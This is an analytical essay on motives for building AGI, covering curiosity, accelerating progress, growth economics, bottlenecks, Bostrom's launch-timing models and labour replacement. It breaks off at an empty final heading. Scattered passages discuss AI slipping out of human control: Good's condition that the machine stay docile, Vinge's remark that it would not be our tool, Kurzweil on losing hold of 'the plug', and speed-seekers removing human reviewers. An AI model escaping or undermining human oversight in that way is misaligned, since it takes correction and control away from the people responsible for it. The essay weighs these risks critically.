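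A system can be general and still be far from AGI. In 2013 DeepMind tested a single learning system on seven Atari video games, with no instruction except to improve its score. It outperformed all earlier algorithms on six of them and was better than people at three. A researcher can learn a lot about generality from a system like this, at low cost and with little danger. It's hard to see what more a researcher would learn about the mind by making the system good enough to replace accountants, and studying a mind doesn't require millions of copies of it.

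Anyone curious about human minds also needs evidence from humans. Newell and colleagues said a more precise test of their theory would have to wait for new experiments, and they were already working on some with human subjects. A working AGI might suggest better hypotheses about the brain, but it could not replace such experiments.

Some leading researchers want more than an understanding of intelligence. At the same Royal Society meeting, DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis described a two-step plan to "solve intelligence" and then "use it to solve everything else". The second step may well require an extremely capable machine, but it is less obvious that understanding intelligence does. The reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton believes that AI should succeed humanity. In a talk described in Amii's *Richard Sutton’s AI Week Keynote* (2022), he said the prize was to understand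 intelligence well enough to create, or become, beings of greater intelligence.

Only AGI can satisfy curiosity about AGI itself. Someone who wants to know whether a machine can match a person at everything, or what it would be like to talk to such a machine, won't be satisfied by a brain scan or a program that plays Atari games. This curiosity is closer to what Oppenheimer described than to Turing's hope of understanding ourselves. Neither kind is much of a reason to hurry, since a theory of the mind would be just as true in 2070 as in 2030. Researchers have more reason to hurry if they want to live to see the answer or to find it themselves, though those who want to find it themselves are partly motivated by credit.

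## Why want progress to go faster than people can make it?

Another common argument for AGI, the acceleration argument, is that progress in science and technology improves people's lives, the limits of human thought slow that progress, and machines could remove those limits. Machines that think faster than people probably would speed up research, but how much depends mainly on the parts of research other than thinking.

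### The last invention

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British mathematician I. J. Good (1966) wrote that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". People now call this superintelligence. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better ones than people can. Good thought the result would be an "intelligence explosion", and that the first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be "the last invention that man need ever make".

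Irving John Good added the condition that the machine must be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. People who quote him sometimes leave this out. For example, organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* stops just before it. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge kept the condition but thought Good had passed over the most disturbing consequence. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that such a machine would no more be our tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

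Vinge compared the coming change with the rise of humankind. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection, which tests each variation on living creatures. People can instead imagine what would happen, so they solve many problems "thousands of times faster than natural selection could". Machines that simulated outcomes much faster than people can would speed up problem-solving again. Vinge expected developments that people had thought were a million years away to happen within a century.

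The comparison works well where the thinker knows enough to predict the result, as when an engineer calculates whether a bridge will stand. But nobody can reliably calculate whether a new drug will damage the liver, so even a very fast thinker would have to test it on something alive.

Vinge was predicting this future more than recommending it, and wrote that he would be more comfortable viewing it from a thousand years away than from twenty. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of his readers, was keener. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, he recalls coming across Vinge's idea in a library book and knowing at once how he would spend the rest of his life. A few months later he published an essay called "Staring Into The Singularity". In *Sites*, a message announcing the essay, Yudkowsky (1996) gave its "Interim Meaning Of Life" as "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" He also wrote that the essay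 explained why it was futile to discuss life after the singularity. Because he thought nobody could describe that life, it is hard to say what benefit he wanted from it.

*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) proposed an institution to bring about the Singularity, and the Singularity Institute followed in July 2000. Its aims later changed a great deal. It came to say that it wanted to make the consequences of an intelligence explosion good rather than bad, and it warned that AIs might compete with people for scarce resources. Yudkowsky became one of the best-known critics of building superintelligence. He still took the intelligence explosion seriously, but no longer assumed that it would turn out well. So believing in rapid acceleration is not enough to make someone want AGI.

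The inventor Ray Kurzweil thought that progress had been accelerating since the first cells. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution, in which each stage supplies the tools for making the next. He claimed that the pace of progress was doubling every decade, so that the twenty-first century would see about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. A pace that doubles smoothly every ten years gives about 15,000. He may have counted each decade at its final speed, or allowed for his further claim that the acceleration is itself accelerating. The claim is difficult to check because nobody has a unit for a "year of progress".

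An essay about Kurzweil, *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), reports his forecasts that AI will do everything a human can do by 2029, and that by 2045 people will have multiplied their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with it. The merger matters to his argument because it is how he expected people to keep up with the machines.

*Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, contains the most detailed recent version of the argument. Amodei imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and guesses that it would deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. The possible results he lists include eliminating most cancer, preventing Alzheimer's and doubling the human lifespan. But he writes that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust", so he rejects the idea that superior intelligence would transform the world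 within days.

Amodei, whose company sells AI, says that AI companies can sound like propagandists when they praise its benefits. He also says that market forces will bring about many of the benefits anyway, unless the risks prevent that, and this is one reason he gives for Anthropic to talk mostly about risks. If he is right, the wish for faster cures can't fully explain why Anthropic builds AI, because other companies would produce many of the cures without Anthropic.

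### Speed, copies and self-improvement

Machines could speed up research in three ways. The first is by thinking faster. At 50 times human speed, a year's thinking takes about a week. Amodei assumes a speed of 10 to 100 times human. Speed helps most when each step depends on the one before, as in a long mathematical proof. But it only helps if the thinking is good. Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand years of "doggy living", would ever produce a human insight.

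Amodei expects that the computers used to train a powerful model could later run millions of copies of it, which could work separately or together. Copies help when researchers can divide up the work. A thousand copies can explore a thousand ideas at once, but they can't begin the second stage of an experiment before the first has finished.

Recursive self-improvement is the most dramatic of the three, and Yudkowsky's early essay shows why. In a passage that Papworth, in *Eliezer S Yudkowsky and Singularity*, quotes from it, he starts from the rule that computing speed doubles with every two years of work. Suppose computers reach human ability and take over the work. Their first doubling takes two years. They are then running twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on:

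2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4

The series has infinitely many terms but adds up to four years, after which computers would, on paper, be infinitely fast. Yudkowsky put the date at 2021 and added that he would like to do it sooner.

The sum assumes that each doubling takes the same amount of thinking and nothing else. An early reader of Vinge objected to the second assumption in *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*, arguing that "a simple resistive term" can make any singularity non-singular, because nothing works perfectly. Suppose every new generation of chips has to spend three months in a factory, however fast its designers think. The gaps between doublings then shrink towards three months instead of zero, so speed never becomes infinite and there is no singularity in the mathematical sense. But computers would still become about sixteen times faster every year.

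Good's argument has a similar gap. It shows that an ultraintelligent machine could build a better one, but not how much better or how quickly. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* later identified the central issue as the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much intelligence a machine gains by using what it already has to improve itself. If each round gains much less than the last, the process may stall. Amodei expects self-improvement to happen but to matter less than people imagine. In a footnote reproduced in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, he says that factors other than intelligence will eventually limit the effect of smarter AI on the rest of science. A participant replied that he didn't see how anyone could be confident that there was no way around those factors.

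### Are ideas getting harder to find?

The assumption that each step takes the same amount of thinking is one that economists have tested. Many of their models of long-run growth use a simple equation for ideas:

g = α · N

Here g is the rate at which the economy becomes more productive, N is the effective number of researchers, and α is research productivity, the growth each researcher contributes. If α stays constant, a fixed number of researchers can keep the economy growing at a steady rate forever, and doubling their number doubles the growth rate.

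In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) found that α has been falling. For the United States as a whole, they measured g as growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra workers and equipment don't account for. They measured N by dividing spending on research and other intellectual products by the earnings of highly educated workers. Since the 1930s, research effort (N) had risen 23-fold and research productivity (α) had fallen 41-fold. Growth had fallen by less than half, because the additional researchers made up for most of the decline.

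National figures could be misleading if, for instance, researchers were spreading out over more and more products. So Bloom and colleagues also looked at particular technologies. The density of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years for decades, a pattern called Moore's Law, but keeping this up took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity fell by about 5% a year in raising crop yields and at a similar rate in reducing deaths from cancer and heart disease. It also fell in more than 85% of the firms they sampled. Clancy's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* reviews this work and other evidence that each further improvement takes more research effort.

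The finding is slightly narrower than it sounds, because Bloom and colleagues define an idea as something that raises productivity by a constant percentage. They admit that a more accurate title would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. Researchers may be having as many good ideas as ever in the ordinary sense. But the finding is still a problem for Kurzweil. American growth rates have been fairly stable or even declining for a very long time, and an economy that grows by a steady 2% a year takes about 35 years to double its yearly gains, rather than Kurzweil's ten.

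It also gives supporters of AGI one of their better arguments. If research productivity falls by about 5% a year, the world has to double its research effort roughly every 13 years just to keep growing at the same rate. Countries have managed something like this by sending more people to university and into laboratories, but the size of the population limits how many researchers they can have. Machines could keep research effort growing beyond that limit. On this view, we need AGI even to maintain the current rate of progress.

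Machines might also deal with one of the causes. Bloom and colleagues cite work by the economist Ben Jones, who found that inventors were getting their first patents later in life and working in larger teams. He argued that people have to learn more and more before they can add anything new. A machine has to learn this material too, but its owner can then copy the machine as often as they like, as Gubrud pointed out in 1997.

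However, a one-off increase in the number of researchers wouldn't speed up growth forever. A tenfold increase would make up for about 45 years of decline in research productivity at the historical rate. The effect might run out much sooner. Bloom and colleagues suggest that research productivity in semiconductors may have fallen so steeply because research effort grew so fast. If progress uses up the easier ideas, faster progress uses them up sooner. To sustain faster growth, the number of machine researchers would have to keep growing, or they would have to keep getting better.

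Recursive self-improvement could make progress go faster than people can make it, and falling research productivity would not obviously stop it. The Moore's Law figures imply that each doubling took roughly 15% more research than the one before. With that increase added to Yudkowsky's series, the second doubling takes about 1.15 years instead of one, and the third takes about eight months instead of six. The total rises from four years to a little under five. Falling productivity alone would prevent the explosion only if each doubling took at least twice as much research as the one before. The time spent in factories and on experiments is a much bigger obstacle, because faster thinking doesn't directly shorten it.

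### The slowest step

Suppose that a fraction p of a project consists of work that AI can speed up by a factor of k, and that the rest takes as long as before. A project that used to take one year now takes (1 − p) + p/k years, so the overall speed-up is

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, and use it to calculate how much faster a program runs when part of it is split across many processors. If AI can speed up only half the work, the project can go at most twice as fast, even if that half takes no time. If AI makes 90% of the work a thousand times faster, the project goes about 9.9 times faster.

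| Share of the work sped up (p) | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |

People usually use the formula to argue against rapid acceleration, but it also helps explain why someone who wants rapid progress would want AGI and not just better tools. A specialised program may do one task thousands of times faster than people and still barely speed up the whole project. A system that can do nearly all the tasks raises p, and once k is fairly large, raising p matters far more than raising k further.

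Amodei's case for AI in biology relies on this. His best evidence that AI can make discoveries is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and won its creators a Nobel Prize, but he concedes that it is a narrow tool in a narrow domain. Biologists have long complained that such tools can analyse data but can't produce more of it. He replies that he means a "virtual biologist" that would also invent methods, design experiments, and run them by controlling laboratory robots or telling people what to do.

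The same reasoning counts against a gentler route that Vinge called intelligence amplification, which means using computers, networks and perhaps brain implants to make people more capable. He thought this was probably a much easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than building a separate machine. Someone who wants faster science for its benefits should be happy with it. But if the machines speed up a thousandfold and the people working with them don't, the people soon become the slowest step. Anyone who cares mainly about speed is then under constant pressure to leave them out.

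Drug development shows how much of a speed-up the formula allows. Suppose, for illustration, that a drug takes ten years to develop. Researchers spend four of those years thinking, for instance about which molecule to try and what the results mean, and six waiting for cells, animals and patients to respond. An AI that thinks 100 times faster cuts the four years to about two weeks, but the drug still takes just over six years. Development is then about 1.7 times faster, and a smarter AI could hardly improve on that unless it also shortened the waiting.

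Now suppose the waiting falls from six years to one. If people did the thinking at their usual speed, the drug would take five years, twice as fast as before. With the AI, it would take a little over one year, nearly ten times as fast. A tenfold speed-up therefore depends on shortening both the trial and the thinking.

### Amodei's limits and his reply

Amodei compares intelligence to the pilots in an air force, who are of little use once they outnumber the planes. He lists five things that could limit what extra intelligence achieves:

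- The outside world has its own speed. Cells and animals grow at a fixed rate, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little data from accelerators to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead.
- People impose constraints through laws, habits and the behaviour of governments.
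- Physical laws set limits that no amount of intelligence can get around.

He replies that most of these limits loosen over time. An AI might find a way to learn from cells in a dish what researchers now learn from live animals, help build a bigger accelerator, or improve how trials work. He considers only the physical laws absolute, and expects the other factors to hold intelligence back a great deal at first, then less and less as it finds ways around them.

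In biology, he thinks that about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, drives more than half of all progress. He argues that more talent could make such discoveries at least ten times as frequent. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters. The discoveries also tend to come later than they could have. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it for general gene editing. Many of the discoveries began as small projects that few people thought promising, so money doesn't seem to have been the main constraint.

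These are sensible reasons, but his examples are all discoveries that worked. To know whether talent was the constraint, we would also need to look at the ideas that seemed just as promising at the time and failed after years of experiments. The same people may make several discoveries partly because an early success brings them a better laboratory. And if ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, the hundreds of overlooked discoveries he expects could run out sooner than he thinks.

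Amodei argues that much of the delay in clinical trials comes from testing drugs that barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need a huge trial to tell whether it is worth having. They need fewer patients to test a drug that works very well. The first mRNA COVID vaccines won approval in nine months, and Amodei thinks two months might have been enough. If developing a drug took about a year from start to finish, researchers could fit several rounds of trial and error into a decade.

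The vaccines are a favourable example, however, because a fast-spreading disease soon infects enough people in a trial to show whether a vaccine works, and governments had unusually strong reasons to hurry. Even a very good drug for preventing Alzheimer's might take many years to show an effect. Amodei recognises this problem for ageing, and says researchers would need reliable biological markers to see early on whether a treatment was working. They would also have to show that the markers predict longer lives, which could take a long time too.

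Amodei can also reply that the formula describes a single project. With enough copies, AI could develop a hundred drugs at once and have them all ready after six years. Medicine might then make many years' worth of progress even though no single drug came much sooner. This is a good answer if the drugs don't depend on one another and there are enough hospitals and volunteers to test them. But if each discovery has to build on the last, six-year trials would leave time for only one full round in a decade. Amodei accepts this limit. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one.

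### What economists expected in 2026

In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, the economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) try to work out how bottlenecks would affect the whole economy. They treat production as a set of tasks that are all essential, so that doing more of one can't fully make up for doing less of another. Total output stays finite even if output from most tasks is infinite, because it is limited by the scarcest tasks, which they call "weak links". In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) gives the example of computers that can invert matrices very quickly while people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

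Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, 87% of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would not have happened. Automating a task makes little difference at first, because firms switch when the machine costs the same as the worker. The gain comes later, because machines have been improving at least three percentage points a year faster than people.

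They then simulate two futures. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth speeds up but reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy automate as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes and income becomes infinite in the model around 2060. Infinite income isn't a literal prediction, but the result shows how much growth depends on whether machines eventually take over the last weak links.

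The estimates are fragile. Jones and Tonetti call their results preliminary, and they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research which tasks firms had automated each year, a step they describe as "heroic". Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, published a few weeks before the 29 March version of their paper, cites the paper for output only 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion that might become detectable some time after 2100. Forecasts for the next ten years also vary widely. Jones and Tonetti report Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise annual productivity growth by less than 0.1 percentage points, and Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel's estimate of 0.7 points.

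People who believe in bottlenecks can still expect a lot from AI. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports that Jones accepts that AI abilities will keep growing very rapidly and thinks AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era. But he expects only modest effects on economic growth in the medium term because so many other things also have to change.

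These forecasts don't directly contradict Amodei. The slower simulation assumes that automation continues much as it did with tractors and spreadsheets, whereas he starts with a machine already better than a Nobel Prize winner at most kinds of thinking. He is also talking mainly about biology, where a cheap pill that prevented dementia would be a huge advance even if it added little to measured output. But the forecasts are evidence against inferring from AI's rapid progress that everything else will soon move as fast.

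### Is faster better?

Even if AGI would speed up progress tenfold, that doesn't mean we should want it to. People who want progress usually have particular benefits in mind, such as cures for diseases that kill people while they wait, but a general speed-up would also bring new weapons and new ways to commit fraud. Jones points out that weak links may delay the benefits of AI without delaying the harms. AI has to improve nearly every link in the chain to make an economy much richer, but someone can do serious damage by breaking just one, for example by using an AI that is superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

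Institutions adapt slowly, too. Suppose a government takes five years to notice a new technology, argue about it and pass a law. If technology advances ten times as fast, those five years bring fifty years' worth of change at the old pace, and the law is written for conditions that no longer exist. Amodei shares at least part of this worry. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he says that humanity is about to gain "almost unimaginable power" and that it is "deeply unclear" whether our social and political systems are mature enough to use it.

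AI would probably help governments draft laws and analyse evidence faster. But much of the delay in politics comes from people needing to hear about a proposal, disagree over it and accept the result, and they can't do that at 50 times human speed. Governments could save time by consulting people less, but many people would not regard that as progress.

Some of the bottlenecks in research also exist for a good reason. A clinical trial delays a treatment partly so that doctors can find out whether it harms people. Amodei would like to shorten trials by making drugs that work better, which seems reasonable, but a company in a hurry could also shorten them by checking less. More generally, people who review a machine's work slow it down, so anyone who wants the most speed has a reason to remove them. Kurzweil acknowledged that progress would "literally get out of our control", and that we would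 lose the illusion of having a hand "on the plug".

Bottlenecks may therefore be useful. In its summary of a talk by Jones and Tonetti, the Princeton webinar series Markus' Academy puts the delay before any explosive growth at 75 years and suggests that this may give humanity time. Good wanted the ultraintelligent machine built early because he thought our survival depended on it, but he also needed it to be docile. Learning to control such a machine is also a research problem, and building the machine sooner leaves less time to solve it.

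## Does waiting for AGI cost lives?

Nick Bostrom (2026) writes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that 170,000 people die each day worldwide, or about 62 million a year. If AGI would soon lead to cures for most of what kills them, each year of delay would lead to tens of millions of preventable deaths. But AGI might also kill everyone, and a delay could save lives by making that less likely. Which effect is larger depends mainly on how fast the risk would fall, which nobody knows.

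Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their 2025 book about superintelligence *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that one could equally say that if nobody builds it, everyone dies. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for severe heart disease, because a patient who refuses the operation dies of the disease. He prefers this to the comparison critics have made with Russian roulette, because someone who refuses to play Russian roulette is safe.

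In online discussions of why people try to build AGI, participants have suggested that some hope to become immortal themselves, to upload their minds (run them on a computer), or to bring back people they have lost. These are mostly guesses about other people's motives, so they don't show how common such hopes are. Bostrom's argument needs only medicine that cures disease and reverses ageing, which is far less speculative than uploading or resurrection.

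### Astronomical Waste

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) considered a much larger loss from delay. Stars are burning energy that an advanced civilisation could use to support people, so potential lives are lost every second before humanity colonises space.

Bostrom estimated how many lives a delay would lose. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, contains about 10¹³ stars. With technology that engineers have only outlined on paper, each star could power about 10⁴² computer operations a second, and a human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷. That is enough to simulate 10³⁸ people at once, so a century's delay would mean about 10³⁸ fewer lives, and a one-second delay about 10²⁹ fewer. Counting only biological humans, with ten billion around each star, he estimated that a one-second delay would still mean more than ten trillion fewer lives.

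A utilitarian, who wants as much well-being as possible, might conclude that technology should advance as fast as it can. Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should put safety first. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas people today could realistically change the date of colonisation only by years or decades. Extinction would lose the whole future. If that future lasts a billion years, 1% of it is ten million years, so cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth about ten million years of delay. (Bostrom's own figure is "over 10 million years".)

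This reasoning gives full weight to people who may never exist. The 2003 paper also considers a "person-affecting" ethics, which counts extinction as bad for the people it kills, but not for preventing others from being born. If nobody alive today could live to see space colonised, extinction would shorten each person's life by about 40 years. Bostrom thought this loss was in the same "big ballpark" as the harm from poverty and disease. But he thought it overconfident to put the chance that some people alive today will live to see colonisation below 1%. Someone who cares only about existing people would then want speed as well as safety, because anyone who dies of old age before colonisation misses its benefits. This makes his 2026 paper less of a reversal than it looks.

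### Counting only people alive now

The 2026 paper works out the person-affecting view in detail and leaves future generations for later work. In its simplest model, people have 40 more years to live on average. After a successful launch of superintelligence, everyone has the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, and lives another 1,400 years on average. A launch that has a probability x of killing everyone increases life expectancy if

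(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever x is below about 97%.

The 97% comes almost entirely from the assumption of 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the same calculation would give a limit of 33%. The calculation also treats a 1-in-35 chance of 1,400 years as equal in value to a certain 40 years. Bostrom admits that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. His later models allow for this caution and for caring less about the distant future. In these models, waiting somewhat longer is often better, but the best delay is usually still less than ten years.

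Critics also objected that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves out future generations. In a forum discussion of the paper, one argued that this choice decides the answer in advance, and that people alive today do care whether humanity continues. Another participant doubted that they care very much, citing falling birth rates, weak climate policy, and a survey in which people did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked directly. Bostrom responded that working out what follows from a moral view is standard practice in philosophy. That is fair, but the omission matters a great deal here because, on his 2003 figures, there could be so many future people that giving each of them even a tiny weight would put safety first again.

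### What a year's delay has to achieve

Nobody has to choose between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. A simple model can compare launching now with waiting a year. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year. Suppose that success gives everyone still alive a very long life, and failure kills everyone. Let p₀ be the risk of failure now and p₁ the risk in a year's time. An average person's chance of reaching the long life is 1 − p₀ if the launch is now. If it is in a year, they have to survive the year first, so waiting is better if

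(1 − 0.0075)(1 − p₁) > 1 − p₀

Suppose the extinction risk is 10% now. If waiting a year would lower it to 9%, waiting is better, because the chance of a long life rises from 0.900 to 0.903. If the risk would fall only to 9.5%, waiting is worse, because the chance drops to 0.898. About 62 million people would die during the year, while lowering extinction risk by one percentage point would save more than 80 million lives on average, in a population of just over 8 billion.

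| Risk now | Waiting a year is better if the risk falls below |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.25% |
| 5% | 4.28% |
| 10% | 9.32% |
| 20% | 19.40% |
| 50% | 49.62% |

People who think the risk is high should be easy to persuade to wait, since a small improvement in safety would justify a delay. If the risk is below 0.75%, even eliminating it would not justify waiting a year.

Bostrom uses a similar model to calculate the best launch date, but with a death rate of 2.5% a year. A constant death rate has to be that high for people to live another 40 years on average. The actual rate is much lower now and would rise as the people alive today grew older, so his figure overstates the number of deaths during a short delay more than threefold.

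This makes a large difference. Rearranged, his formula implies that it is best to launch once the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where m₀ and m₁ are the annual death rates before and after superintelligence, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. Suppose safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, which makes r about 0.105. The limit is then about 19% with Bostrom's death rate, but 6% with the actual one. Starting from a risk of 10%, someone who used his death rate would launch immediately, and someone who used the actual rate would wait nearly five years.

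The best launch date also depends on a person's age and health. If the risk is 10% now, a healthy 20-year-old does better by waiting a year even if that lowers the risk only to 9.9%. Someone with a 10% chance of dying within the year gains nothing by waiting, even if the risk falls to zero. So Bostrom thinks that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch if they consider only themselves, though he notes that grandparents may want to wait for their grandchildren's sake. An AI developer who is afraid of dying could therefore have good selfish reasons to take a risk that is bad for most people. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and worried that it would be rational for selfish actors who value their own survival to accept even more.

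### Would the cures need AGI, and who would get them?

If something narrower than AGI could provide the cures, far fewer people would die because of a delay in building AGI. The futurist David Wood argues on his blog that AI with restricted features could deliver the humanitarian benefits that leaders hope to get from advanced AI. Bostrom agrees that medical progress from another source would weaken the case for hurrying. For example, if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, he thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence, because their risk of dying during that wait would be about the same as their risk over less than ten years now.

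However, Bostrom doubts that AI systems just short of AGI would reduce deaths quickly, because new treatments have to go through long trials and then spread around the world. The same obstacles would slow down cures developed with AGI, yet in his models the death rate falls as soon as the launch succeeds. Delay would still do harm if there were a lag, since cures that take ten years to arrive would arrive a year later if the launch were a year later. But the deaths caused by the delay would happen a decade from now, and other medical research would have those ten years to find ways to prevent some of them.

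The models also assume that the cures reach everyone. If only half the world gets them, the calculation is the same for that half, but the other half faces the same risk of extinction without living any longer. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off strengthens the case for speed, because they have less to lose and more to gain. This is true only if the treatments reach them, and he leaves aside which countries would benefit most. His supporters could reply that treatments tend to get cheaper, and that a wait of ten or twenty years matters little to someone who will then live for centuries. But many of the poorest and sickest people would die before the treatments reached them.

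### Does delay make AGI safer?

If safety research achieves nothing, people die during the delay and AGI becomes no safer. In Bostrom's formula, r is then zero and the limit on acceptable risk returns to 97%, so people should launch even at a 95% risk.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) points out that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe. He models a company that has just automated software engineering and could build AI that outperforms top human experts within 18 months. If the company goes at full speed, the risk of catastrophe is 75%. It could instead spend up to a year on safety research first. Its computing power quadruples in a year, so if it starts a year late, it can follow the same development path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, leaving more for safety research. The risk then falls to 8%, even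 if safety research is only just productive enough for Gan's plan to work.

In the simple model, Gan's scenario overwhelmingly favors waiting, which raises an average person's chance of a long life from 25% to about 91%. But the scenario relies on the judgments of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, not on measurements. Someone who assumes an initial risk of 2% and slow progress on safety would conclude that waiting is worse.

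Delay can also create risks. If development slows down, a dangerous model already in use has more time to cause a catastrophe. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, adds that superintelligence could protect humanity from other threats, such as engineered diseases, so postponing it leaves people exposed to them for longer. He concludes that delay tends to reduce the total risk if the risk from AI is high compared with the others, and to increase it otherwise. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. For instance, the work might move to less careful developers or to the military, or chips might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances very suddenly when it ends.

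Bostrom favors developing AGI quickly, but thinks the best time to pause is after it exists and before anyone deploys it widely. Safety researchers could then study the actual system and use it in their work. He expects a few weeks or months of very rapid progress on safety, followed by about a year of fast progress and then diminishing returns.

This is convenient for people who want AGI soon, since they can hurry now and promise to be careful later. It also requires a company to stop when it has the most to gain from continuing. Bostrom himself observes that the leading developers are only a few months apart, so one that stopped alone could soon lose its lead. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) estimates that a leader could pause for about 12 months before a rival overtook it, but that figure mostly reflects the 12-month catch-up time assumed in its model.

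Someone can also want the cures very much and still favour a delay. Amodei, who hopes AI will eliminate most cancer, now argues that slowing down could allow a year or two for safety work, according to Gan.

### Who may take the gamble?

Most of the people who would live or die by the launch of superintelligence have no say in it, unlike a heart patient deciding whether to have surgery. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who wants to jump an opening drawbridge to save five minutes, at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The driver at least asks his passengers, whereas Häggström doubts that Sam Altman has asked anyone's permission to risk their life.

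He also warns against accepting the same risk repeatedly. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% chance of extinction for AI's benefits. If companies accepted a 2% risk with each new model, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases.

In *Full speed ahead!*, his reply to Bostrom's 2026 paper, Häggström asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He doesn't ask for everyone's consent, because giving each person a veto would stop almost any large project. He complains that Bostrom never mentions consent, and doubts that most people would accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000. That is only a guess, but Bostrom's calculations don't show what people would choose either.

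People who want to build AGI quickly can reply that those who would die during a delay haven't agreed to it, and that a mostly healthy majority could outvote them. This is a serious problem for any vote. But a launch puts everyone in new danger, including people who would otherwise have lived for decades, while a delay leaves people with the dangers they already had. A majority that chose to wait could also change its mind a year later, which it couldn't do if it chose to launch and AGI caused human extinction.

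Bostrom worries that a short pause in building AGI could become permanent. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, they will have reasons to wait each time the question comes up. The risk depends partly on how the pause ends. A company that pauses alone has to decide again when a rival catches up, but a worldwide ban could last as long as governments were willing to enforce it.

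## Why aim to replace human work rather than assist it?

Nearly everyone wants cures for disease, but far fewer people want a machine that can do their job, because most adults live on what they earn. Some who want to build such a machine hope to free people from work they would rather not do. Others want the money that employers now pay in wages. Both groups can support the same company, though they would disagree about who should get the proceeds.

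The hope of escaping work is older than AI. In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that within a hundred years people in the richer countries would be four to eight times better off and might work about fifteen hours a week. He thought their main problem would be how to fill their leisure. He expected people to share out the work that remained, so his prediction did not depend on machines that could do everything. Incomes in rich countries have grown about as much as he expected, but most full-time employees still work more than twice the hours he predicted, so greater wealth evidently doesn't bring leisure automatically.

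### What the world's wages are worth

*Keep the Future Human* argues that companies want AGI, rather than just better software, because AGI could replace workers one for one. The world economy produces roughly $100 trillion a year, and labour's share of it was 53.8% in 2020, according to figures that Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) reproduce in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*. Workers therefore earn about $54 trillion a year, and a company that captured 1% of that would take in about $540 billion.

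To collect 1% of the world's wages, an AI company would probably have to replace far more than 1% of workers. If its AI does a job for a tenth of the wage, the company has to replace people who earn 10% of the world's wages. Employers keep the other nine tenths, or pass it on to their customers if they have to compete. If several companies sell equally good AI, competition could also push its price down towards the cost of running the computers. Then even a company that put millions of people out of work might not make much profit. So the calculation explains investors' interest better than it predicts their returns.

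*Keep the Future Human* also claims that AI companies don't expect anyone to pay thousands of dollars a year for a productivity tool, whereas an employer would pay that much to replace a worker. But a tool that lets someone earning $80,000 a year do 25% more could be worth up to $20,000 a year to an employer with a use for the extra output. The bigger difference is that the number of people to assist limits how many assistants a company can sell, but doesn't limit sales of machines that work alone.

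### Is full automation inevitable?

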